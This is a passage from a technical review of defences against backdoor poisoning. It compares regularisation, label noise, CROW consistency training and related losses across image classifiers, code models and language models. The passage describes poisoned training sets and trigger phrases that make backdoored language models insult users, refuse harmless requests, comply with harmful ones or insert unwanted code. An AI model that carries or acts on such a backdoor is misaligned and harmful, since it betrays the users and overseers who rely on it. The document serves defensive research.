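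Regularisation matters because it shrinks the family of classifiers the learner can choose from. Consider a linear classifier that separates the clean data with margin $\gamma$, and triggers that move an image by no more than $\gamma$. Manoj and Blum prove that if the learner may only use weight vectors of length at most $1/\gamma$, it can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set with the full margin. This failure to fit could alert the defender, but the resulting classifier may still respond to the trigger. The result also covers only whether the learner can fit the poisoned data, whereas a defender needs to know how accuracy and attack success change with regularisation strength.

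### A region where accuracy is high and the backdoor fails

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured this for simple classifiers. They introduce the poison gradually, through a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w\; L(D_{\text{clean}}, w) + \beta\, L(D_{\text{poison}}, w) + \mu\,\Omega(w)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned examples have no influence, and at $\beta = 1$ they count as much as any others. The penalty $\Omega$ is usually the squared length of the weight vector $w$, and $\mu$ is its strength. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's label, as $\beta$ rises. Its steepness at the start gives the backdoor slope:

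$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\partial L(D_{\text{trig}}, w^*(\beta))}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A slope near 0 means a little poison has hardly any effect, and a slope near 1 means the classifier starts learning the trigger almost at once. For simple classifiers, a formula evaluated at the unpoisoned model can give the slope without retraining for every setting.

Cinà and colleagues tested support vector machines, logistic classifiers and ridge classifiers on two-class tasks such as sevens against ones, airplanes against frogs, and tench (a fish) against trucks. Each task had 1,500 training images, and in the main comparison they poisoned 10% of the data. They tried ten penalty strengths for the linear classifiers. For support vector machines with a radial kernel, they also varied $\gamma$, which controls how sharply the decision boundary can bend, for a total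 of 50 combinations.

Some settings gave both high clean accuracy and low attack success. For the radial kernel, the best of these combined a strong penalty with a small $\gamma$. The range of such settings narrowed when the patch grew from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels on digits or from 8×8 to 16×16 on CIFAR-10, and when a faint pattern became more visible on the fish and truck images.

For linear classifiers, Cinà and colleagues write that the region consists of weakly regularised models. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts their learning curves and their advice to regularise as much as accuracy allows.

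### A worked example of the free region

The same region appears and shrinks in a small invented example. A linear classifier gives each image the score $a\,o + b\,t$, where a positive score means "deer". The object feature $o$ is 1 for deer and −1 for trucks. The trigger feature $t$ equals the trigger strength $s$ on triggered images and 0 on all others. A share $p$ of the training images are triggered trucks labelled "deer", and the rest are correctly labelled deer and trucks.

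Suppose training minimises the average squared error against labels of 1 and −1, plus $\mu(a^2+b^2)$. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the trigger turns a truck into a "deer" only while $ps^2 > \mu a$. The backdoor therefore fails once

$$\mu > \frac{p s^2 (1-p)}{1 - 2p - p s^2}$$

and if $ps^2$ is at least $1-2p$, no penalty removes it. The table gives the penalty needed:

| Poisoning rate | Trigger strength 1 | Trigger strength 2 | Trigger strength 3 |
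|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.90 | none |

The penalty works because it mostly suppresses features that few training images support. In this toy model, ordinary deer and trucks stay correctly classified at every strength because $a$ remains positive, so clean accuracy does not fall.

Regularisation lowers clean accuracy because real data contain small groups of unusual images. If the triggered trucks are replaced with delivery vans that look like cars apart from one detail and are correctly labelled "truck", the algebra is the same. A penalty that blocks a trigger therefore also makes the classifier misclassify any group of images that is equally rare and equally faintly marked. The penalty can block the trigger without lowering clean accuracy only if the trigger is weaker, counting both its rarity and its faintness, than everything the classifier needs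 for ordinary images.

The tasks in the experiments by Cinà and colleagues favour the defender in this respect. They chose the pairs of digits on which their models were most accurate, and airplanes and frogs are easy to tell apart. Work on provable defences also suggests that easy tasks tolerate more noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) adds random noise to training images and labels, and guarantees that predictions stay correct up to a given amount of poison. On ones against sevens, aggressive noise extended the guarantee against label flipping to 3.5% of the training set. The paper says this is possible for sufficiently easy tasks, and warns that accuracy drops sharply once the image noise is too large.

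### Smaller networks and shorter training

For neural networks, Cinà and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the size of the network instead of a penalty. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All figures are in per cent:

| Network and training | 5% poisoned: clean accuracy | 5% poisoned: attack success | 15% poisoned: clean accuracy | 15% poisoned: attack success |
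|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 95.88 | 41.63 | 95.68 | 88.04 |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 97.37 | 52.56 | 97.20 | 88.93 |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 97.81 | 71.97 | 98.26 | 94.40 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 98.81 | 80.67 | 98.90 | 95.09 |

None of these settings stops the attack, which still succeeds four times in ten under the best of them. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness depends heavily on how much of the data is poisoned. Moving from the last row to the first lowers clean accuracy by about three points at both poisoning rates, but it lowers attack success by 39 points at 5% poisoning and by only seven at 15%.

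The backdoor slope is much less informative for these networks. In the estimate closest to $\beta = 0$, all eight slopes lie between 0.9955 and 0.9992. The ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs has a slope of 0.9955 at both poisoning rates, although attack success is 42% at one and 88% at the other. The slopes are so close partly because the arctangent maps all steep curves to a narrow range just below 1.

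Ordinary training settings can matter as much as a dedicated defence. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) studies models that many participants train jointly. With no defence active, better settings lowered the success of one strong attack by 10.3 percentage points. The paper's recommended settings reduced accuracy by at most five points when there was no attack. A regulariser could therefore look better than it is if it is compared with a badly tuned baseline.

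### Four regularisers at one strength each

None of this involves a term that acts on the relations between images, as neighbour consistency does. The closest evidence is in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, by Truong and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50s on photographs of five kinds of flower, replacing 10% of the target class's images with images of other flowers, each marked with a black square and relabelled as the target class. They ran each regulariser 50 times, ten for each target class.

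The soft nearest neighbours loss, which depends on how close images with the same or different labels lie in feature space, reduced average attack success the most, from 82% to 51%. A contrastive loss and logit squeezing (a penalty on large class scores) reduced it less. All three lowered clean accuracy only slightly. Manifold mixup, which blends feature vectors and labels, left accuracy unchanged and was the only regulariser that did not affect attack success more than accuracy.

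The contrastive loss weakened the backdoor on average, which is somewhat surprising. This loss pulls images with the same label together, so a triggered rose labelled "daisy" should move towards the daisies. Neighbour consistency would then be expected to strengthen the backdoor. The two terms differ, because the contrastive loss acts on features and uses the given labels directly, but the result is still a reason to treat the earlier predictions about neighbour consistency as tentative.

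The printed formula for the soft nearest neighbours loss rewards the network for placing images with *different* labels close together. If the experiments used that form, the loss would have discouraged triggered images from forming a separate cluster, which might explain its larger effect.

Truong and colleagues held every hyperparameter constant, so their results give one point per regulariser and can't show how accuracy or attack success changes with regularisation strength. The points are also noisy. Attack success varied far more between runs with the soft nearest neighbours loss than with the other regularisers. Even without regularisation, another experiment in the same paper gives an average attack success of 75% for the same dataset, network and trigger, compared with the 82% baseline. Anyone who swept the consistency weight with one run per setting could easily mistake such variation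 for an effect of the weight.

### A roughly linear exchange

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, found a much less favourable curve on ImageNet. Their attack can make the network classify an image as any of 1,000 classes. The trigger is a grid of black and white squares that encodes the target class. Classes with similar features get similar codes, so the network can learn most of the codes from very few examples. With 2,000 poisoned images, or two per class, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time.

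When they fine-tuned a poisoned model on clean images, attack success fell roughly linearly with the clean accuracy that they were willing to lose. The exchange rate was poor, and it got worse with more poison. In their main tests, they stopped any defence that lowered accuracy by more than 2%. Fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data then gave these results:

| Poisoned images | Attack success before | Attack success after |
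|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1% | 70.3% |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 8,000 | 95.7% | 95.5% |

The linear relation doesn't apply to every defence. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, hardly reduces clean accuracy, but it did no better here.

The trigger can change the shape of the curve, and early stopping shows this most clearly. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a random code in a patch of the same size and position. The network learned these codes only once it had started to overfit, after about 70 epochs, so early stopping removed the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. With 5,000 poisoned images, the random codes succeeded 2.1% of the time. The network learned the related codes gradually throughout training, and stopping early enough to prevent this would have greatly lowered clean accuracy.

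With random codes, the network has to memorise each class's trigger from about five images, whereas with related codes, thousands of poisoned images together help it learn the triggers. Consistency regularisation also acts mainly on late memorisation, so its curve should depend on the trigger in the same way, but this is untested. Random codes were no longer an easy case at 8,000 poisoned images, where they succeeded 100% of the time.

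Two methods that repair an already trained model show a similar trade-off. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), raising the main hyperparameter lowered both clean accuracy and attack success on all three datasets. The chosen value was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, so the useful range depends on the dataset. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a penalty that favours smoother solutions, and removing it raised accuracy slightly but left more of the backdoor in place.

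### Adding label noise on purpose

Label differential privacy offers a more direct way to weaken labels. It randomises them so that the trained model reveals little about any single one. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise, with smaller values giving more. The basic version, randomised response, adds symmetric noise. Each label stays unchanged with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

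where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, a label survives only 23% of the time.

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested two refinements on CIFAR-10. LP-2ST trains a first model on part of the data, then uses its predictions to limit the random choice of label for the remaining data to a few likely classes. With two candidates, a label stays the same 73% of the time. ALIBI adds noise to all the labels once and estimates the original labels during training.

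The attack added a patch to 2,500 images, half of one class, and relabelled them. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 91.24% and attack success was 98.1%. LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced accuracy by 13 points to about 78%, and attack success by 59 points to about 39%. With ALIBI, accuracy and attack success fell in proportion.

One likely reason for ALIBI's weaker result is that symmetric noise, much like label smoothing, leaves "deer" as the most common label among triggered trucks. LP-2ST can do better, and Razmi and colleagues suspect this is because its first model ranks both the true class and the target class highly for a triggered image, which gives the second stage a chance to pick the true one. Sharpening the first model's predictions raised clean accuracy and lowered attack success, whereas changing the noise level improves one measure but worsens the other.

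They then poisoned only 10% of the class, or 500 images. At the least noise they found that kept attack success at or below 1%, ALIBI reached 89.53% clean accuracy, less than two points below the undefended model in the stronger attack, while LP-2ST reached only 79.9%. ALIBI no longer traded accuracy steadily for robustness but suppressed the attack with little loss of accuracy, and the order of the two methods reversed.

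These experiments favour the defender in one respect, because Razmi and colleagues trained only the classification head of a pretrained ResNet-50, so the features could not adapt to the trigger. The features can adapt when a consistency method trains the whole network.

### Sudden jumps and collapses

Attack success can also rise abruptly as a setting changes. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) varies a threshold that determines which suspect images a model may train on. With 5% of images patched, values from 0.1 to 0.4 balanced clean accuracy and attack success well, but attack success rose sharply at 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold is a filter, not a regulariser, but the reason for the jump probably applies to both. Guo and colleagues needed only 150 patched images for a 99% success rate, so a small change that lets a few more poisoned labels take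 effect can restore the whole backdoor. A defender who tests only a few widely spaced consistency weights might miss such a jump.

In a collapse, the defence destroys clean accuracy along with the backdoor. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) describes an attack that can target any class. Pruning and distillation defences drastically reduced the attack's success rate but also lowered clean accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the network recognises these triggers with the same features it uses for real objects, so there would be no separate capacity to remove.

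The worst outcome for a defender is losing clean accuracy without reducing attack success. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) tests whether smoothing test images or reducing their colour depth disrupts triggers that vary from image to image. At one setting, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.65% to 35.24% while attack success was 99.67%. Even with clean accuracy down to 22.87%, the attack succeeded 89.94% of the time. These results show that a trigger can survive changes that make the model misclassify most clean images. They don't show what a consistency term would do, because these operations change the input after training.

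Too high a consistency weight could also make the network collapse to the trivial solution of giving every image the same prediction. On a balanced ten-class test set, such a network would have 10% clean accuracy. Its attack success rate would be 100% if that prediction were the target class and 0% otherwise.

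## Consistency regularisation in language and multimodal models

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) varied the weight of a consistency term on a backdoored code-writing language model and measured both attack success and usefulness. A comparable sweep is missing for image classifiers.

The CROW method repairs a model that already has a backdoor, using 100 examples that the defender trusts, whereas label-noise methods train on unchecked labels. Because a language model writes text instead of choosing a class, a text-quality score replaces clean accuracy.

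### Consistency between layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector after each layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Min and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that hidden states changed smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model. In a backdoored model, a trigger caused abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. They suspect the model overfits the few poisoned examples.

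CROW penalises abrupt changes. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$. One training step then works as follows:

1. Run a clean example through the model and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$.
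2. Shift the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases this loss: $H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}})$.
3. Run the shifted vectors through the model and compute the consistency loss again, giving $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
4. Adjust the model to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and $\lambda$ is the consistency weight.

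The shift stands in for the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Five passes over the 100 examples took under four minutes on one GPU for every model tested.

The loss compares layers within a single run. It does not compare the shifted input with the original, as view consistency would, or one example with another, as neighbour consistency would.

Smooth layers could block a backdoor. If every layer moves every hidden state by at most $\tau$, two inputs that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $d + 2N\tau$ apart after $N$ layers, so a trigger that barely changes the input can't change the output much. Min and colleagues make a similar argument about how much each layer can amplify a difference. But the fine-tuning only enforces small steps on clean text and slight alterations of it, so neither argument guarantees protection against a trigger that looks very different. A large enough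 $\lambda$ should also make the model less useful, because a layer that leaves every hidden state unchanged contributes nothing to the output.

### Attack success and usefulness

Min and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public training set. They used three triggers, "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", separately and in combination, for a total of five attacks. The triggers make the model either insult the user (sentiment steering) or refuse harmless requests (targeted refusal). For the two CodeLlama models, they used only one attack, in which "BadMagic" makes the model insert an unwanted line into Python code.

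They measured usefulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade the model's answers to MT-Bench questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in per cent, then the MT-Bench score. The Llama-2 and Mistral rows are averages over the five attacks.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 / 2.51 | 10.17 / 5.27 | 0.52 / 3.77 |
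| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 / 4.39 | 66.41 / 4.61 | 4.72 / 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 / 2.65 | 30.31 / 5.48 | 2.08 / 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 / 4.99 | 62.97 / 4.79 | 7.00 / 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33 / 3.41 | 42.51 / 5.30 | 1.81 / 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 / 5.18 | 78.36 / 5.11 | 1.72 / 4.54 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.41 / 3.00 | 3.07 / 4.76 | 0.87 / 3.95 |
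| CodeLlama-13B, code | 72.97 / 3.18 | 9.92 / 4.83 | 2.99 / 4.53 |

(The published average for the undefended Llama-2-7B on refusal is 92.09%, but the five individual results average 84.09%.)

CROW suppresses the backdoor far better than ordinary fine-tuning in the first six rows. It also seems to improve usefulness over the undefended models in five of the eight rows, which Min and colleagues count as preserving performance. But the undefended models are a poor baseline, because the sentiment and code models started with very low scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples is closer to CROW with a consistency weight of zero, and CROW's usefulness scores are 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than fine-tuning's in every row. If the two training recipes are otherwise comparable, the consistency term accounts for this loss.

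The averages also hide partial failures. On targeted refusal, the "BadMagic" attack still succeeded 19.63% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and the attack that combines all three triggers succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B.

### The consistency weight

The weight sweep used CodeLlama-7B with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Ordinary fine-tuning appears in the first row as an approximation to weight 0:

| Consistency weight | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
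|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 3.07% | 4.76 |
| 0.5 | 4.35% | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.61% | 3.89 |
| 5.5 | 0.87% | 3.95 |
| 7 | 0% | 3.50 |
| 11 | 0% | 3.23 |

Raising the regularisation weight from 0.5 to 5.5 lowers attack success without reducing usefulness. Above 7, usefulness keeps falling even though no backdoor remains. Min and colleagues chose 5.5 for this task and call the method relatively insensitive to the weight, particularly between 0.5 and 5.5.

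The sweep is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning alone had already removed nearly all of this backdoor. Fine-tuning alone also did better than weight 0.5 on both measures. The test set, HumanEval, has only 164 programming tasks, so the drop from 4.35% to 0% amounts to at most seven successful attacks, and the difference between weights 5.5 and 7 amounts to at most one. A sweep on targeted refusal, where ordinary fine-tuning mostly failed, would have been much more informative.

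The one result of that kind suggests a sharper response. For the "BadMagic" refusal attack on Llama-2-7B, raising the weight by 1 from 11, the standard value for refusal, cut attack success from 19.63% to below 3%. An increase of less than a tenth therefore determined whether the defence worked well. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the weight needs careful tuning.

The size of the perturbation mattered less. Between $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$, attack success on CodeLlama-7B was 0% and the MT-Bench score stayed between 3.83 and 3.89. But on Llama-2-7B, removing the perturbation and keeping only the plain consistency loss raised the success rate of the "BadMagic" targeted-refusal attack from 19.63% with full CROW to 48.97%. On sentiment steering, the plain loss did nearly as well as CROW (1.59% attack success against 0.53%) and gave a better MT-Bench score (4.15 against 3.80).

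Which weights are useful also depends on how the loss measures distance. When Min and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with KL divergence, a weight of 1 was enough for 0% attack success, with a score of 3.66. At a weight of 5.5, the score fell to 3.29.

### Later tests of CROW

CROW did much worse in a later comparison. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, tested it on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. The backdoors were in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download to adapt a language model to a task. The task was school mathematics, the poisoning rate was 5%, and each figure averages over five attacks:

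| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after CROW | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77% | 74.55% | 72.27% | 69.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74% | 71.72% | 70.60% | 70.40% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18% | 78.59% | 59.68% | 56.69% |

CROW had almost no effect on the backdoor and lowered task accuracy by up to three points. One researcher worked on both CROW and this comparison, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain these results.

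The poisoning rate was higher than in the original tests, but I expect the type of backdoor to matter more, though this is only an inference. Ordinary clean examples teach a model to answer harmless questions, which counteracts insults and needless refusals, but they may contain no harmful requests for the model to refuse. An adapter might also have made the model more willing to answer harmful requests in general, in which case weakening the response to the trigger would leave the measured success rate high. Huo and colleagues' own defence addresses refusal directly by steering hidden states towards the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the trusted base model. It reduced average attack success to between 39% and 50%.

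*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CROW against an attacker who builds the model and can poison as much of the training data as they like. The backdoor makes the model express a biased opinion about a topic, and in some attacks the topic itself is the trigger. The paper also tested CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens with those of a second, trusted model. Both types of defence could mitigate the backdoors, but only by making the model substantially less useful or by using a lot of computation. The heavy computation fits CleanGen, which runs two models for every answer, so CROW presumably caused the loss of usefulness.

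Min and colleagues had reported a much better result for a topic trigger. At a 1% poisoning rate, CROW reduced the success rate of an attack triggered by mentions of Joe Biden from 38.09% to 0.58%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 3.52 to 3.97. The stronger attack used by Das and colleagues may explain the difference. They used higher poisoning rates and also trained on answers that joined a normal response to a biased one, which could tie the backdoor to abilities the defender wants to keep.

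### Matching features and separating outputs

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that trains on untrusted data from the start, as label-noise methods do. The team poisoned 5% of the training examples for multimodal image-captioning models so that a visual trigger made the model write "banana".

Each training image has two views, the original and a copy in which a random patch covering 1% to 5% of the image is masked, shuffled or replaced. The full loss is

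$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv-dis}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ is the squared distance between the two views' features, taken from the middle of the model. This is view consistency applied to features.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv-dis}}$ is the cosine similarity between the two views' predicted token probabilities. Minimising it pushes the predictions *apart*, the opposite of consistency regularisation.
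- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ penalises predictions whose entropy falls below a threshold, which discourages overconfidence.

View consistency cannot correct predictions that are wrong but stable. Fang and colleagues treat this stability as a symptom of the backdoor, and their second term penalises it.

They expect the penalty to produce a strong gradient when the two outputs are almost identical, but their formula implies the reverse. If $\theta$ is the angle between the probability vectors $p$ and $\tilde p$, the gradient of their cosine similarity with respect to $p$ has length $\sin\theta/\|p\|$. This shrinks to zero as the vectors align, so the penalty has the least effect on the most stable predictions. It also can't distinguish a stable wrong answer, such as "banana" for a dog, from a stable correct one. The first two terms also partly conflict, because identical features tend to produce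 identical outputs.

The defence nevertheless weakened all six attacks on the OpenFlamingo model. A higher CIDEr score means that captions more closely match those written by people.

| Training data | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended | CIDEr: undefended | CIDEr: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.3% | 0.8% | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 98.9% | 48.7% | 1.5 | 45.5 |
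| Blended pattern | 98.5% | 58.6% | 1.9 | 41.3 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.9% | 38.7% | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 96.7% | 45.8% | 74.2 | 78.0 |
| Input-aware trigger | 98.1% | 27.1% | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| Two triggers (DualKey) | 98.9% | 30.7% | 79.6 | 83.7 |

Attack success remains at 27% or more, which would be a poor result for an image classifier. The first row gives the clearest measure of the loss in caption quality, about 10%. The undefended scores of 1.5 and 1.9 are hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues describe CIDEr as a measure on clean images, but elsewhere attribute near-zero scores to the model's behaviour when the trigger is present.

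They also varied the three weights one at a time:

- **Raising $\lambda_1$** generally lowered attack success, while caption quality rose and then levelled off.
- **Raising $\lambda_2$** lowered attack success almost continuously, with slightly worse captions at the highest values.
- **Raising $\lambda_3$** improved captions at small values and kept attack success low. Larger values brought little further gain.

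From this they conclude that the method is insensitive to its hyperparameters. Their test of the separate terms against the patch attack suggests otherwise:

| Terms used | Attack success rate | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 1.5 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ | 65.6% | 22.9 |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv-dis}}$ | 53.7% | 35.5 |
| All three | 48.7% | 45.5 |

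Setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero raises attack success by 17 points and halves CIDEr, so the claim can hold only within a limited range of weights. Even within that range, the claim is hard to reconcile with the steady effect of $\lambda_2$. Fang and colleagues also list the need to adjust the weights for different models and tasks as a limitation.

About two thirds of the fall in attack success occurs when $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$, the actual consistency term, is added, although they call $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cv-dis}}$ the core of the defence. This is a rare direct measurement of view consistency against a backdoor. It does not isolate the effect of the consistency loss, because no run used altered images without that loss, and the order in which the terms are added can affect how much each seems to contribute.

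### Deceptive Cross-Entropy

A defence for code-writing models is even closer to label-noise training, though it has no consistency term. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changes the loss so that a badly fitting target has less influence as training goes on. In these models the "label" is the correct next token, and a poisoned example trains the model to write code with a security hole or an infinite loop.

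Let $y$ be the given label, $p$ the model's prediction, $V$ the number of possible tokens and $e$ the epoch. The loss first smooths the label, then blends it into the prediction:

$$y' = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{V}, \qquad p' = \alpha^{e} p + (1-\alpha^{e})\,y', \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_k y'_k \log p'_k$$

The smoothing parameter $s$ is 0.1 by default and the blending parameter $\alpha$ is 0.99. Because $p'$ contains part of the label, the loss is lower than it would be for the prediction alone. When the label's predicted probability is near zero, this limits the gradient to $\alpha^e/(1-\alpha^e)$ times that of $-p$, whereas the cross-entropy gradient has no limit. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the limit is 99 in the first epoch, 9.5 in the tenth and 4.5 in the twentieth.

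The next table gives BLEU, which measures how closely generated code matches a reference solution, followed by attack success in per cent. Lyra has 1,600 code-generation examples, 5% of them poisoned. Bugs2Fix has 46,680 code-repair examples, 1% of them poisoned.

| Dataset and model | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Deceptive Cross-Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra, CodeBERT | 56.00 / 56.97 | 58.37 / 0 | 59.42 / 0 |
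| Lyra, CodeT5 | 70.60 / 98.79 | 58.73 / 0 | 70.26 / 0 |
| Bugs2Fix, CodeBERT | 72.28 / 96.72 | 72.01 / 0 | 72.01 / 0 |
| Bugs2Fix, CodeT5 | 71.50 / 98.82 | 71.13 / 91.04 | 73.54 / 0.05 |
| Bugs2Fix, CodeT5p | 69.67 / 97.44 | 72.32 / 96.29 | 72.50 / 0.05 |

Generalised cross-entropy either removes the backdoor or barely affects it, and it lowers CodeT5's BLEU score on Lyra by 12 points. The new loss works in every row, though it sometimes reduces clean performance slightly. In another attack on CodeT5 with Lyra, which inserted the trigger once instead of three times, the new loss lowered BLEU from 74.72 to 71.66.

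The results also hold for a larger model and on a test of whether the generated code works. After training on a poisoned set of 15,800 examples, CodeLlama-7B solved 26.83% of HumanEval tasks with cross-entropy and 31.71% with the new loss. It solved 32.93% after clean training. The new loss reduced attack success from 63.41% to 1.22%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the protection to the limited gradient and to the order in which models learn. On Lyra, attack success stayed low at first, then jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. But the limited gradient can't be the whole explanation on Bugs2Fix, where training lasted only two epochs. In the second epoch, a label with 1% probability still has a gradient multiplier of 33 under the new loss, compared with 4 under generalised cross-entropy at the common setting $q = 0.7$, yet the new loss gave better protection.

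Raising $\alpha$ increases both BLEU and attack success, so it controls the trade-off between clean performance and robustness. Changing $s$ has little effect on attack success, much as label smoothing alone did little against image backdoors, but too much smoothing lowers BLEU. With no smoothing, BLEU dropped to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients, but the formula does not obviously predict them. After 20 epochs at $\alpha = 0.99$, a label with 50% probability still has a multiplier of 1.4, compared with 2 for cross-entropy, so the cause could also be a numerical problem in the implementation.

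Yang and colleagues recommend values of $\alpha$ from 0.985 to 0.995. The exponent magnifies small differences within this range, so by epoch 20 the gradient limit is 2.8 at $\alpha = 0.985$ and 9.5 at $\alpha = 0.995$. A value tuned for two epochs may therefore work poorly for twenty. An attacker who knows about the loss could add more poisoned examples so that the model learns the trigger before the limit tightens. They discuss this attack but do not test it.

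## Choosing settings without knowing the trigger

A defender can measure clean accuracy with a few thousand trusted images, but measuring attack success requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. Researchers could plot the trade-off curves in earlier sections because they planted the backdoors themselves. Ordinary hyperparameter tuning keeps whichever setting scores best on validation images, so it doesn't account for attack success.

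Suppose a defender trains with four consistency weights (the numbers are invented):

| Consistency weight | Validation accuracy | Attack success rate (unknown to the defender) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 96% |
| 1 | 92.4% | 99% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 35% |
| 10 | 90.2% | 8% |

The defender picks weight 1, the most vulnerable of the four. Weight 5 would have lowered attack success by 64 points and measured accuracy by only 0.3 points. With 5,000 validation images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so weight 1 may not be more accurate than weight 5.

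The choice gets worse if the validation images come from the suspect dataset. If 5% of them carry the trigger and the attacker's label, every triggered image that a model assigns to the attacker's label counts as correct. Weight 1 then scores 92.7% and weight 10 scores 86.1%, so a true gap of 2.2 points looks like 6.6. Symmetric label noise shrinks the differences between settings without changing their expected order, so a validation set with only accidental errors of this kind can still be good enough for choosing a setting.

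*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, by Lachnit and Karame, contains a measured example. In its jointly trained (federated) models, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.2 for the honest participants gave comparable clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the models resisted backdoors much better at 0.2. Lachnit and Karame write the defender's aim as

$$\min\ \text{attack success} \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{defended}} \le \epsilon$$

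where $A$ is clean accuracy and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. A defender can estimate the loss on clean data, but has no way to compute the quantity in front of it.

One workaround is to choose the strongest setting that keeps clean accuracy acceptable. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) similarly recommends, for its own repair method, starting with a high value of the main setting and lowering it only if performance on clean data drops noticeably. In the invented table, a defender who accepts a one-point loss in clean accuracy would choose weight 5. That is far better than weight 1, but the backdoor still works a third of the time without the defender knowing. The workaround also depends on stronger regularisation always weakening the backdoor, which it may not do for neighbour consistency when poisoned images are each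 other's neighbours.

### Planting a test backdoor

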